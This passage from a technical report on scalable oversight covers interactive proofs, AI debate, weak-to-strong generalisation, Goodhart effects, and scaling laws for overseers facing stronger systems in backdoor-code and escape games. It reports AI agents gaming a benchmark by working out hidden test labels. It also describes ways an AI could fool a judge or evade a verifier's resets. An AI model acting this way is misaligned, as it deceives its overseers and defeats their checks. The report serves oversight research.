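With 100 variables, degree 3 and a field of about 2⁶¹ elements, the bound is 300/(2.3 × 10¹⁸), or about 1.3 × 10⁻¹⁶. *Formal Verification of the Sumcheck Protocol* (2024) contains a formal proof of the bound.

This formula does not depend on the prover's computing power. As the field grows, the chance of a successful lie goes to zero at the same rate for every prover, so the convergence is uniform in capability. The limit is therefore the same whether the prover's power goes to infinity before the field size, after it or alongside it. This is a proven bound of the kind that a defender of a fixed overseer needs.

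The verifier's work still grows with the number of variables, though not with the number of combinations, so it increases if more capable AI systems take on larger problems. With a million variables instead of 100, the verifier has to go through a million rounds, and the same field gives a bound of about 10⁻¹². The proof also assumes that the prover can't predict the random numbers and can affect the verifier only by answering its questions, so it doesn't cover a prover that can tamper with the verifier's computer.

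Adi Shamir used the same technique to show which problems an interactive proof can check. PSPACE is the class of problems that a computer can solve, however long it takes, using memory that grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. IP is the class of problems for which an unlimited prover can convince a verifier whose running time is limited in the same way. Shamir's theorem is that IP = PSPACE. PSPACE includes the problem of deciding whether the first player can force a win in a game of Go with a limited number of turns. A verifier with no grasp of strategy could therefore check the answer, even if it came from a player far beyond any human. The equality also means that no amount of extra capability in the prover lets such a verifier check a problem outside PSPACE.

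A large capability gap does not always defeat oversight. But the things people most want to check about AI systems, such as whether a contract is sound or a plan is wise, depend on human judgement instead of a formula. Theorists represent that judgement as an oracle, a black box that takes a question and returns yes or no. In *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023) point out that IP = PSPACE is false in general once the computation can consult an oracle.

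The small example above suggests why. The original question concerned only values of 0 and 1, but the verifier's last step was to evaluate g at 10 and 7. A formula has a value at those points, but a lawyer who can say whether a clause is acceptable has no opinion about one whose yes-or-no features are set to 10 and 7. *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding* (Guan, Kalai and colleagues, 2026) notes that the theorem still holds if the verifier can also consult a polynomial that extends the oracle's answers to such points. Nobody has such a polynomial for human judgement.

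### Debate between two AI systems

One way round this is to add a second AI system. Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, proposed training two AI systems to argue in front of a human judge. Each answers a question, they take turns making short statements, and the judge decides which gave the most true and useful information. The game is zero-sum, and the proposal depends on the claim that lying in it is harder than refuting a lie.

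One of their examples is counting primes. Suppose Alice states how many primes there are below 2¹⁰⁰ and Bob says she is wrong. Alice has to give a count for each half of the range, and the two must add up to her total. If her total is false, at least one of those counts is false too, and Bob picks it. After 100 halvings they are arguing about whether one particular number is prime, which the judge can check. Otherwise, the judge only has to add and subtract.

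Irving and colleagues proved that a polynomial-time judge can settle any problem in PSPACE by watching two AI systems debate, if both play optimally. Without a second system, a judge who only examines a proposed solution is limited to NP, problems whose solutions are easy to check. Unlike IP = PSPACE, the debate result still holds when the judge consults a black box. Irving and colleagues present these results only as analogies and do not expect machine learning to reach all of PSPACE.

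The theorem takes limits in the same order as the pessimistic argument, keeping the judge fixed while giving the debaters unlimited power, but it reaches the opposite conclusion. This is partly because it needs the debaters to match each other rather than the judge to match them. Irving and colleagues say that the debaters have to be about equally strong, because a much stronger Alice might tell lies that Bob can't refute. Debate therefore fails if Alice improves without bound while Bob stays the same, but it may work if they improve together, however far they surpass the judge. Using two copies of the same model is an easy way to keep them equal.

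Equal strength between the debaters turned out not to be enough. In *Debate update* (2020), Barnes and Christiano reported on debates between people about physics problems. A dishonest debater could often build an argument that both sides knew was wrong somewhere, but neither knew where. Barnes and Christiano call this the obfuscated-arguments problem. Their simplest illustration uses RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that a quick test shows isn't prime, but that nobody is known to have factored. The dishonest debater claims that it has no prime factors, because there are none below some number X and none above X. The honest debater knows that at least one of these statements is false, but couldn't reliably say which without being able to factor the number.

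The 2018 theorem does not capture this problem because it takes the debaters' computing power to infinity while the problem stays the same. An unlimited Bob would factor the number. Real debaters have finite computing power, and a dishonest one can choose an argument whose flaw is too hard for either of them to find. The outcome therefore depends on the debaters' power relative to the difficulty of finding the flaw, and making both copies stronger does not help if the liar can make the flaw harder to find at the same rate. Barnes and Christiano do not describe this in terms of limits, but they do say that the hope for debate had rested on unbounded debaters and was "overly optimistic".

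They conclude that an argument can be trusted only if checking steps at random would reveal a flaw, because the argument is short or because it would take many flaws to make its conclusion false. If a fraction ε of the steps are wrong, the probability that k random checks find a mistake is 1 − (1 − ε)^k, which for small ε depends almost entirely on the product kε. In an argument of a million steps with one fatal mistake, a thousand checks find it about 0.1% of the time. But if the conclusion can be false only when at least 1% of the steps are wrong, 300 checks find a mistake at least 95% of the time, whether the argument has a million steps or a trillion.

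### Protocols for finite debaters

Later protocols are designed to protect an honest debater whose computing power is limited. In doubly-efficient debate, one AI writes out an entire argument in steps that a person could judge, the other points to a step it says is wrong, and the human judge checks only that step. Brown-Cohen and colleagues proved that the honest side can win with little more computation than it needs to solve the problem, even against a liar with unlimited computing power. The number of human judgements does not grow with the length of the argument. *Debate is efficient with your time* (2026) also finds that a judge needs to inspect very little of a debate's transcript. However, doubly-efficient debate requires that a complete argument exists and that the AI writes it all out, which may be impractical for a long argument.

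*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) goes back to splitting a claim into parts without writing everything out. The prover, Alice, breaks her claim into smaller ones, and the estimator, Bob, gives each a probability of being true. Alice then has to pick a probability to dispute and say whether it is too high or too low. In the RSA example, Bob could give middling probabilities to "no factor below X" and "no factor above X", and Alice, who can't factor the number either, would struggle to show that one of them was wrong. Bob no longer has to find the flaw, as long as he gives probabilities that Alice can't exploit. The paper proves that he can do this with effort comparable to hers.

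But Bob can also defeat a true argument by doubting many parts of it. An honest Alice is therefore sure of winning only if she can find a stable argument, one whose conclusion does not change much when the probabilities of its parts change slightly. If she can't, the protocol rejects her claim even if it is true, but Bob can still beat false claims on average. A July 2026 version corrects an error in the original main theorem caused by the definition of stability.

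Both protocols still need one of the two systems to argue for the truth. Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026), in *How to Avoid Debate*, object that this may not be realistic, and show that a single untrusted prover can be enough if the computation is robust. A computation is robust if its final answer stays the same even when a fraction ε of the human judgements it relies on are changed. A false answer then requires many false judgements, and the verifier can find one by spot checks, as in the calculation above. They think robustness is a natural requirement, because people make mistakes and an answer that depends on every one of a thousand judgements isn't worth much. Without robustness, the answer can depend on any single judgement, so the verifier may have to check them all.

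Some of their protocols are sound against any prover, and others only against provers with limited computing power, because they rely on cryptography. In the second group, the order of limits matters again. Someone who makes C guesses at a secret key of k bits succeeds with probability about C/2^k. The attack succeeds if C goes to infinity with k fixed, but fails if k goes to infinity first. A better attack could need far fewer guesses. Guan and colleagues mention recent results found by AI, still under review, that reportedly undermine some standard cryptographic assumptions.

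Guan and colleagues avoid cryptography by having the verifier restore the AI to a saved state before each question, so that the AI has no memory of the other questions and can't adapt its answers to them. For robust computations, this works even against an AI of unlimited power. They tested the protocol on computations that needed between 256 and 67 million judgements, with a simple image classifier as the judge and a bound of about one in a trillion on the chance of accepting a false answer. The verifier needed a median of about 76 judgements across this range. Checking became faster than redoing the computation at about seven million judgements, and took an eighth of the time for the largest computation. But the guarantee fails if the AI can store notes anywhere that the verifier doesn't reset, which would be hard to rule out for a system with internet access.

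### Experiments with weak judges

Irving and colleagues ran a first experiment with pictures of handwritten digits. The judge was a program that saw only six pixels of each picture, while the two debaters saw the whole picture. One debater argued for the right digit and the other for a wrong one, and they took turns revealing pixels. When the six pixels were random, the judge was right 59.4% of the time. When the debaters chose the pixels, the honest debater won 88.9% of the time, or 74.4% if the dishonest one did not have to name a digit in advance. The debaters chose their moves by an extensive search with full access to the judge, so they played this tiny game close to optimally.

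Language models later made more natural debates possible. In 2024, Akbir Khan and colleagues found that debate helped judges answer questions about a text that only the debaters could see. The same year, Zachary Kenton and colleagues found smaller gains on tasks such as mathematics and coding, where the judge was a weaker model but could see everything the debaters could. The second setup is closer to overseeing a more capable AI, because the judge is limited by ability rather than by access to a text.

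Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal studied that situation in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026), using 976 programming problems and 120 visual puzzles from ARC-AGI-2. A stronger model proposed a solution and argued for it, and a weaker model judged whether it was correct. In the debate condition, a second copy of the stronger model acted as a critic and could agree or disagree. The score is macro-F1, which gives equal weight to the judge's performance on right and wrong solutions.

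| Debater and judge | Task | Debater solves alone | Judge solves alone | Gain from adding a critic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | 62.5% | 12.5% | +14.0 points |
| Opus 4.6, Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | 60.5% | 28.8% | +15.7 points |
| Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | Code | 73.7% | 65.2% | +14.0 points |
| gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | Code | 67.7% | 59.0% | +1.4 points |
| Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | Code | 65.2% | 52.0% | −0.2 points |

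The last two results are indistinguishable from zero, and the gain for the larger Qwen pair fell to 7.3 points with a simpler prompt. The two pairs with the widest gaps in solving ability were among those that gained. According to Elasky and colleagues, a gain requires a critic that is better than the unaided judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and a judge that checks what the critic says instead of just summarising it. In the gpt-oss pair, the judge did some checking of its own in 82% of its correct verdicts without a critic, but in 31% of them in debate.

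On this evidence, a gap between critic and judge can help, because the judge has something to gain from the critic. But there are only five pairs, and the puzzles and the code differ in difficulty as well as in the models used. In other experiments by Joshua Engels and colleagues, debate succeeded less often as the overseen system became stronger.

These results also provide little evidence about the theorems. In theory, debate gets its power from the back-and-forth that narrows a dispute to one small point. Elasky and colleagues found that the critic's first statement produced the whole gain and that rebuttals added nothing. In the pairs that benefited, the judge's score ended up within three points of the critic's, so the judge was mostly relying on the critic's ability. That works as long as the critic is competent and honest. The experiment didn't train any model to win debates, and a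 critic trained that way might be less helpful.

### Biased judges, informal questions and imperfect training

The theorems define the correct answer as the one the human judge gives. In *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026), for example, the oracle's value on a question is the human judgement on it. Random mistakes are not a serious problem. If each of 101 people independently has a 60% chance of being right, the majority is right about 98% of the time. But if they all share the same false belief, asking more people doesn't help. Irving and colleagues worry about this because people tend to accept arguments for what they already believe. They think debate works above some threshold of judging ability, and say it is an open question whether humans are above it.

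A strong AI can also search for arguments that the judge wrongly accepts. In the sum-check protocol the verifier chooses the questions at random, but in a debate the AI systems largely decide what the judge is asked. Suppose, for illustration, that a judge wrongly accepts one argument in a million, that each argument has an independent chance of being one of these, and that the opponent can't talk the judge out of the mistake. An AI that tries a thousand arguments on a good model of the judge has about a 0.1% chance of finding one that works, while an AI that tries ten million almost certainly finds one. Under these assumptions, the outcome depends on the number of arguments tried multiplied by the judge's error rate, so a fixed judge that makes any such errors will eventually be fooled as the AI tries more arguments. Sum-check has no equivalent weakness, because its verifier never misjudges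 a polynomial.

Many questions also lack an argument that a judge could check step by step. Barnes and Christiano note that experts are often justifiably confident of things they couldn't prove to a layperson in any reasonable time, because their confidence comes from experience. An AI could have a lot of this kind of knowledge. A proof that an AI carried out a procedure correctly also doesn't show that it was the right procedure. MIRI's concern about plans with long-term consequences therefore largely remains, unless someone can break the judgement of such plans into steps that people can assess.

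Debate relies on training in a way that interactive proofs do not. The soundness of sum-check holds for every prover, regardless of its training or goals. Most guarantees for debate assume optimal or near-optimal play, and Irving and colleagues acknowledge that no practical system will play optimally. They know of no theory showing that training two systems against each other converges to optimal play, although it has worked well in Go. In one failure they describe, both systems could learn to be honest and, with no lies left to expose, forget how to expose them. One system could then start lying again and win for a while.

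## The capability gap as the variable, and chains of overseers

The theorems on debate assume near-optimal play, so we can't use them to estimate how often a real overseer would catch a real AI system, or how that rate changes as the capability gap grows. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) tried to measure both in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*. They treat oversight as a game between the overseer, called the Guard, and a usually more capable system, called Houdini, that tries to get past the Guard.

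### Elo scores and four oversight games

Engels and colleagues give each player an Elo score, the kind of rating that chess players have. If the Guard's score is E_G and the Houdini's is E_H, the Guard wins with probability

1/(1 + 10^((E_H − E_G)/400)).

Each language model gets two scores in each game, one as Guard and one as Houdini, based on its results against the other models. When the Guard's and Houdini's scores are equal, the Guard wins half the time. If the Guard leads by 400 points, it wins 91% of the time, and if it leads by 800, it wins 99%.

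They measure general ability by a model's score on Chatbot Arena, a public site where people compare the answers of two models. They assume that general ability affects the score in a game in three stages. Below some level, a model can't play at all and its score stays at a floor. Above that level, the score rises linearly with general ability until it reaches a ceiling, when the model has nothing left to learn about the game. A slope of 1.25 in the middle stage means that 100 more points of general ability bring 125 more points in the game.

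They checked this on a counting game in which two players take turns adding between one and four to a total, and whoever reaches 21 wins. The models wrote programs to play it. Apart from some deviations among the weaker models, the scores started flat, rose, and levelled off once the programs played the winning strategy.

The four games that represent oversight gave the results below. The last column gives the estimated chance that oversight succeeds if the final system is 400 general points above the first Guard and the overseers use the best number of intermediate steps.

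| Game | The Guard's task | Effect of more general ability | Success at a gap of 400 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debate | Judge which of two debaters is right | Guards improve, Houdinis hardly change | 51.7% |
| Mafia | As one of five villagers, find the hidden opponent | Both improve, Guards faster | 13.5% |
| Backdoor Code | Notice that a program contains a hidden fault | Houdinis improve much faster | 10.0% |
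| Wargames | Stop an AI from escaping in a role-play | Guards improve, Houdinis hardly change | 9.4% |

Debate's success rate of 51.7% is by far the highest, but it is barely better than guessing, because a judge who picks a side at random is right half the time. Wargames has the lowest success rate even though its slopes favour the Guard. Favourable slopes help only after both sides have improved a lot, and until then the Guard may be far behind.

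The steep Houdini slope in Backdoor Code is also less alarming than it looks, because at least part of it reflects ordinary programming skill. Stronger models more often wrote hidden faults that worked, but their working faults were no harder to detect than those of weaker models. This difference in skill might stop mattering once every model can write a working program.

Engels and colleagues calculated all four percentages by extending fitted lines beyond the data and assuming that no score reaches a ceiling. The models' Arena scores ran from 1,103 to 1,377, a range of 274 points, so no experiment included a gap of 400. They ran most of the experiments between February and April 2025, and each one tested a single step of oversight. They also acknowledge that they prompted the models to deceive instead of training them to, that the games are much simpler than real oversight, and that Arena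 scores measure ability imperfectly. According to *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026), there is no documented case of a leading AI developer using protocols of this kind in production, so evidence from practice is not available either.

### Gap or ratio

An Elo gap is a ratio on another scale. If we define a player's strength as s = 10^(E/400), the Guard's chance of winning becomes

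s_G/(s_G + s_H),

which is the first toy function, x/(x + y). A gap of 400 points is a tenfold ratio of strengths. Suppose both scores rise by 400 points. Someone who subtracts Elo scores would say that the gap hasn't changed, while someone who subtracts strengths would say that it has grown tenfold. The Guard's chance of winning is the same as before, because it depends only on the ratio of strengths.

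This works for scores in the game itself, but for general ability the slopes matter too. If the Guard's slope is 2 and the Houdini's is 1, the Guard's strength in the game is proportional to the square of its general strength, while the Houdini's is proportional to its general strength. The Guard's chance of winning then has the form x²/(x² + y), the second toy function.

The gap in general ability is the scaling variable only if the slopes are equal. Suppose a Guard and a Houdini start with even chances of winning, and both then gain 1,000 points of general ability. By this report's calculation, the Guard's chance rises to 81% if its slope is 1.25 and the Houdini's is 1, but falls to 19% if its slope is 0.75, even though the gap in general ability is the same in both cases. Anyone arguing that oversight fails beyond some fixed capability gap therefore needs to state the level of ability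 too, or show that the slopes are equal.

### How a chain of overseers fails

In nested oversight, a trusted system oversees a somewhat stronger one, which then becomes the trusted overseer of the next. The hope is that a chain of these overseers can span a capability gap far too wide for a single one.

Engels and colleagues divide a total gap in general ability, D, into n equal steps. Let m_G and m_H be the slopes for Guards and Houdinis, and let h be the first Guard's head start, its lead in the game over a Houdini of the same general ability. If we number the steps from j = 0 to n − 1, their formulas give

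Guard's score = j × m_G × D/n

Houdini's score = −h + (j + 1) × m_H × D/n.

Every step has to succeed, so the chain's chance of success is the product of the Guards' chances at each step. The numbers in the rest of this subsection are this report's own calculations from these formulas. They assume a head start of 800 points and a Houdini slope of 1, which are illustrative values that do not come from the four games.

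With equal slopes and a total gap of 4,000 points, a single overseer faces a Houdini 3,200 points ahead of it in the game and succeeds with probability 10⁻⁸. If the gap is split into ten steps of 400 points, each Guard leads its Houdini by 400 points and wins 10 times out of 11, so the chain succeeds with probability 0.39.

That is a large improvement, but it doesn't last if the chain keeps growing. With a 10/11 chance of success at each step, the chance that the whole chain succeeds halves about every seven steps and tends to zero. The table shows this chance for chains of increasing length, with every step fixed at 400 points.

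| Number of steps | Guard slope 0.75 | Guard slope 1 | Guard slope 1.25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.91 | 0.91 | 0.91 |
| 5 | 0.19 | 0.62 | 0.81 |
| 10 | 0.00001 | 0.39 | 0.80 |
| 20 | 6 × 10⁻³² | 0.15 | 0.80 |

A constant capability gap is not sufficient for a long chain to succeed. Each overseer in the table is 400 general points below the system it oversees, but the outcome depends on the Guard slope. With a slope of 1.25, the Guard's lead grows by 100 points per step, and the chance of success levels off near 0.80. With a slope of 0.75, the lead shrinks by 100 points per step, and the Houdini is ahead by the sixth step.

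An endless chain's chance of success depends on how fast the chance of failure shrinks from one step to the next. If the steps are independent and none is certain to fail, the chain has a positive chance of success exactly when the failure probabilities add up to a finite number. Failure probabilities of 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on shrink to zero, but too slowly, because the chance that the first n steps all succeed is 1/(n + 1), which also approaches zero. If the failure probabilities are 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on, that chance approaches 1/2.

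The Guard's lead therefore has to grow, but it can grow slowly. A lead of 800 × log₁₀(j) points at step j, or 1,600 points at the hundredth step, would be enough. Any constant advantage in slope also meets the condition, though the chance of success may still be low. With a Guard slope of 1.01, it levels off at about 0.014.

Taking smaller steps helps the overseers only up to a point. Over the same 4,000 points with equal slopes, 23 steps do better than ten and succeed with probability 0.54, but 100 steps succeed with probability 0.29, and 1,000 steps almost never do. Even a Houdini with no more general ability than its Guard gets past it about 1% of the time, and a chain of tiny steps repeats that risk at every step.

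Engels and colleagues show that the best number of steps approaches D × ln(10)/400 as the game gets easier for the Guard. That makes each step about 174 points. At this step size, and when failures are rare, the chain's total chance of failure is about

0.016 × D × 10^(−h/400).

The scaling variable is D × 10^(−h/400), where D is the distance and h is the head start. The chain fails if D goes to infinity with h fixed, and succeeds if h goes to infinity with D fixed. Multiplying D by ten requires 400 more points of head start for the same result. Engels and colleagues mention that the United States requires nuclear reactors to have less than a 1 in 10,000 chance of core damage per year. A chain across 4,000 points would need a head start of about 2,300 points to fail no more often than that.

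They also report that a larger gap in general ability can make oversight easier, which seems to contradict all this. It happens when they hold the final Houdini's skill at the game fixed. A larger gap then means that the Houdini needed more general ability to reach that skill, so Houdinis near the first Guard's general level must be weaker at the game, and the head start is larger. When they instead apply the same formulas with the lines fitted to their four games, success generally declines as the gap widens.

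### Ceilings and correlated failures

A ceiling on the Houdini's score would change the outcome for very capable systems. Suppose that in the equal-slope example the Houdini can't improve at the game once it is 4,000 general points above the first Guard. The ten-step chain still succeeds with probability 0.39, and that probability stays the same even if the final system is far more capable than the one the last Guard was meant for. A bound of this kind makes a fixed overseer sufficient in the sum-check protocol.

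If the Guards reach their ceiling first while the Houdinis keep improving, extra steps don't help, because a smarter Guard plays no better. The chance of success then goes to zero, as it does for any fixed overseer. Checking whether a chess move is legal has an obvious ceiling, but nobody knows where the ceilings are for judging a long-term plan or for disguising a bad one.

Multiplying the chances at each step also assumes that the steps are independent. Engels and colleagues warn that real steps may not be, and that dependence could make errors worse or better. Whatever the dependence, a standard bound puts the chance that every step succeeds at no less than 1 minus the sum of the failure probabilities, and no more than the success probability of the weakest step. That chance is between 0.09 and 0.91 for the ten-step chain with equal slopes, and between 0.78 and 0.91 for the endless chain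 with a Guard slope of 1.25. So a chain whose failure probabilities have a small sum is likely to succeed even if its failures are correlated.

The bound assumes the failure probabilities are right, but a long chain might change them. An overseer could pass its own check with a small flaw that makes it slightly worse at overseeing the next system. If each handover lowers the next Guard by 50 points relative to its Houdini, the ten-step chain with equal slopes succeeds with probability 0.02 instead of 0.39. Testing each step separately with a sound overseer would not reveal this drop.

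Correlation is more harmful among the checks within a single step, because extra checks that share a blind spot add no more protection than extra judges who share a false belief. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues that existing oversight protocols don't handle this adequately. It considers overseers who must combine many uncertain estimates, such as the probability that the next AI agent will answer a given type of question honestly. Debate suits this task poorly because it breaks a claim into the steps of a deductive argument, while these estimates depend on one another in complicated ways.

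### Weak-to-strong generalisation

Engels and colleagues' overseers don't train the systems they oversee. Other researchers have studied how well a strong model performs when a weaker one supplies its training labels. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023) used small language models as stand-ins for human supervisors. They trained a small model on correct answers, had it label new examples, and trained a larger model on those labels. They called it weak-to-strong generalisation when the larger model did better than its supervisor.

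They measured success by the performance gap recovered, or PGR:

(student's score − supervisor's score)/(ceiling − supervisor's score),

where the ceiling is the score of the same large model after training on correct answers. If the supervisor scores 60%, the ceiling is 80% and the student scores 70%, the PGR is 0.5.

The models came from the GPT-4 family and differed by up to a factor of ten million in training compute. Students nearly always beat their supervisors, but the size of the gap affected the three kinds of task differently.

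- On 22 language benchmarks, PGR rose with the size of the student, and was often above 50% for the largest students.
- On chess puzzles, PGR could exceed 40% when the gap was small, but it fell as the student grew and was close to zero with the weakest supervisors.
- In reward modelling, where a model learns to predict which of two answers people prefer, PGR was usually about 10% and almost never exceeded 20%.

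In the language experiments, larger students made better use of the same supervisor, contrary to the usual expectation about a fixed overseer. They also copied fewer of the supervisor's mistakes. Burns and colleagues improved these results by rewarding the student for confidence in its own predictions, even when those predictions contradicted the labels. With the weakest supervisor and the strongest student, this raised the median PGR from about 25% to nearly 80%.

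They also tried a chain, in which each student labelled data for a slightly larger one. Adding two intermediate models helped on chess, where large gaps had done the most damage. In preliminary experiments, chains helped only a little on the language tasks and not at all in reward modelling.

A simple model, worked out for this report, describes a chain under ideal conditions. Suppose that the ceilings of successive models are evenly spaced and that each student recovers the same fraction r of the gap between its supervisor's actual performance and its own ceiling. As the chain gets longer, the last student's shortfall from its ceiling levels off at (1 − r)/r steps, which is one step if r is 0.5 and nine steps if r is 0.1. Without intermediate models, a student 100 steps above its supervisor would fall short by 50 steps even with r at 0.5. A constant PGR therefore keeps the shortfall bounded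 in a chain, but not under a fixed supervisor.

The reward-modelling result counts against this simple model. With r at 0.1, a chain of three equal steps should raise the overall PGR from 10% to about 19%, yet Burns and colleagues saw no improvement.

PGR also differs from success in Engels and colleagues' games because it measures what a student can do after weak supervision when the student is not trying to deceive anyone. Burns and colleagues point to two other ways in which their experiments may be too easy. Their models had already been trained on a great deal of human text, which included performance at the level the experiment was meant to elicit. Future models may also be very good at imitating human judgements, including mistakes, whereas a small model's mistakes may have been hard for these students to imitate.

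### Unlimited students, labels and training

A student's improvement over the supervisor whose labels it learns from depends on something that stops it from learning the supervisor's mistakes, such as a short training run. Burns and colleagues expected that with infinite data, simple training on weak labels would make the student imitate its supervisor perfectly, giving a PGR of zero. *On Weak-to-Strong Generalization and f-Divergence* (2025) reaches the same conclusion for a student that fits unlimited weak labels perfectly.

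*Quadratic Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Networks via Random Matrix Theory* (Oliveira and Paquette, 2026) works this out for networks with one layer of random units, where training changes only the weights on those units' outputs. A network's strength is its number of units. The teacher trains on perfect data, so its only weakness is having too few units, while the student has infinitely many. On a scale where always predicting zero gives an error of 1, the student's error can't fall below the square of the teacher's, so a teacher with an error of 0.1 can produce a student with an error of 0.01 at best.

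The student gets close to this limit only if its training stops at the right time. It learns the strongest patterns in the labels first, and these are mostly correct. If training continues forever, it also learns the teacher's errors and ends with exactly the teacher's error of 0.1. The student may not reach the limit for some targets that combine several patterns, because the patterns need different stopping times.

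So in this model, making the student infinitely capable while the teacher stays fixed leads to neither disaster nor perfection. The student's lowest possible error stays above zero. If the teacher also improves, that error goes to zero, and does so faster than the teacher's. These results concern formulas that approximate the networks' errors. Oliveira and Paquette expect the results to hold for the networks themselves and report a close match in simulations, but have not proved it.

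The limit set by the teacher depends on why the teacher is wrong. In *Improved Scaling Laws via Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Ridge Regression* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026), the teacher also learns from limited and noisy data and may be badly tuned. If the teacher is tuned as well as possible, the student's error can't fall at a faster rate than the teacher's as the data grow. But if the teacher is badly tuned, the student's error can sometimes fall at the best rate any method could achieve, even when the teacher's error doesn't go to zero. This is probably because a suitably restricted student can average out a teacher's random errors but can't supply knowledge missing from the teacher's labels.

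More labels can also make a student worse. In *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Zeinalpour and Najafi (2026) study linear models that train until they fit their labels completely. In one setting, the student has the same form and training rule as its teacher but can still outperform it, in many cases only if the number of labels is within a certain range. With too few labels it learns too little, and with too many it picks up the teacher's noise. In another setting, the student has more features than the teacher. If labels are scarcer than features, the student outperforms its teacher only within a limited range of label counts. If features are scarcer, it does so only once it has enough features, and more labels then help. They cite large-scale experiments by Busbridge and colleagues in which additional labels eventually removed the student's advantage in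 language models too.

Consistent errors in weak labels are harder to fix. In the theoretical framework of *Limitations of refinement methods for weak to strong generalization* (2025), training on weak labels doesn't produce the correct answer even with unlimited data, because the labels are biased. Bias can also arise when the supervisor labels data unlike its training data. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts* (2025) tested this with image classifiers, and the strong model ended up worse than the weak one for 11 of 19 types of image corruption. One response, proposed in *Trust Functions* (2026), is to train the strong model to distinguish reliable labels from unreliable ones.

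### Letting AI improve the method

Wen, Qiu and colleagues recently used AI systems to look for better training methods. *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* describes their experiment at the AI company Anthropic, in which a model with 0.5 billion parameters supervised one with 4 billion. The task was to predict which of two chat answers people would prefer, much like the reward modelling that had gone badly in 2023. Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four earlier methods and reached a PGR of 0.23. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 then worked on the problem in parallel for five days and reached 0.97. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* gives the total cost as about $18,000.

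Here the supervising model stayed the same and the method of supervision improved, with help from a system more capable than either the supervisor or the student. This supports the view that an overseer's effective ability can grow with AI capability. But the researchers could score every attempt against known correct answers, and they would not have those answers if the student knew more than anyone who could check it. The AI agents also found several ways to raise their scores without solving the problem, including working out some of the hidden test labels, that none of the researchers had predicted.

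The methods also didn't always carry over to new conditions. Wen and colleagues applied two of them to mathematics and programming, changing only their settings. The best method worked on both, but the other failed on programming because it relied on the student's untrained guesses, which were much worse there. They also tried one of the leading methods on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production training system. The score rose by 0.5 points, which was within the noise. Wen and colleagues suspect that they failed to draw out what the larger model already knew, and they list other ways to do this that they haven't yet tried.

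## Goodhart arguments: unlimited optimisation of a fixed proxy

When Anthropic's AI agents worked out some of the hidden test labels, their scores rose without any improvement in the training methods they were meant to develop. This is an example of Goodhart's law. The economist Charles Goodhart wrote in 1975 that statistical regularities tend to collapse once someone uses them for control. The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern later gave the law its usual wording: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) gives the example of universities that want good scientists but count citations, because nobody can easily measure how good a scientist is.

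A proxy is a measured quantity, such as a citation count, that people optimise in place of their true goal. In AI, the proxy is often the score from a reward model trained on human ratings. The argument about very capable AI starts from the fact that every proxy differs from its goal somewhere. A more capable system searches harder for high-scoring outcomes, so it is more likely to find the ones that the proxy gets wrong. The conclusion is that enough optimisation pressure, meaning selection for a high proxy score, will ruin the goal.

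The Goodhart argument takes optimisation pressure to infinity while the proxy stays fixed. If the proxy instead improves without bound first, it becomes identical to the goal, and optimising it does no harm. The order-of-limits interpretation is this report's own, as are the calculations in this section that do not name a source.

The word "ruin" can also mean either that extra optimisation stops helping or that it leaves people worse off than no optimisation would. Some of the theorems below establish only the first.

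### Heavy-tailed and light-tailed error

In the best-developed theory, the proxy is U = V + X, where V is the true goal and X is the error. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) study the average of V among outcomes whose proxy score exceeds a threshold t. Raising t increases the optimisation pressure, while the distributions of V and X stay fixed.

They prove two theorems, which both assume that V and X are independent and that V has a finite average. In their Theorem 5, the error is heavy-tailed, and two further conditions make this precise:

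- The error is subexponential. If the sum of two independent errors is very large, this is almost always because one of them is very large.
- The goal has a much thinner tail than the error. For some power p above 1, t^p × P(V > t)/P(X > t) goes to zero as t grows.

Under these conditions, the average of V among the selected outcomes approaches its average over all outcomes as t goes to infinity, so selection gives no benefit in the limit. Kwa and colleagues call this "catastrophic Goodhart", although the selected outcomes are no worse than average.

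Theorem 6 covers error X with a very thin tail, meaning that P(X > t + 1)/P(X > t) goes to zero as t grows. If V also has no upper bound, the average of V among the selected outcomes grows without limit. Optimising the same flawed proxy harder therefore keeps producing better outcomes on average, even though the error never goes away.

An example with a threshold of 10 shows where the difference comes from. An outcome worth V = 1 needs an error above 9 to pass, while one worth V = 0 needs an error above 10. If the chance of an error above x falls as 1/x³, the better outcome is only 37% more likely to pass. At a threshold of 100 its advantage drops to 3%, so the threshold barely selects for V. If the errors follow a standard normal distribution instead, the better outcome is nearly 15,000 times as likely to pass a threshold of 10.

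### The two orders of limits

Suppose that V has a standard normal distribution, with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and that the error is heavy-tailed with

P(X > x) = (s/x)³ for x above s.

The scale s measures how closely the proxy tracks the goal. The average error is 1.5s. The table gives the average of V among the outcomes that pass each threshold.

| Error scale s | Threshold 3 | Threshold 5 | Threshold 10 |
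|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.28 | 0.77 | 0.31 |
| 0.33 | 2.23 | 0.80 | 0.31 |
| 0.1 | 3.05 | 1.02 | 0.31 |
| 0.033 | 3.23 | 2.90 | 0.31 |
| 0.01 | 3.27 | 5.02 | 0.31 |
| 0 (perfect proxy) | 3.28 | 5.19 | 10.10 |

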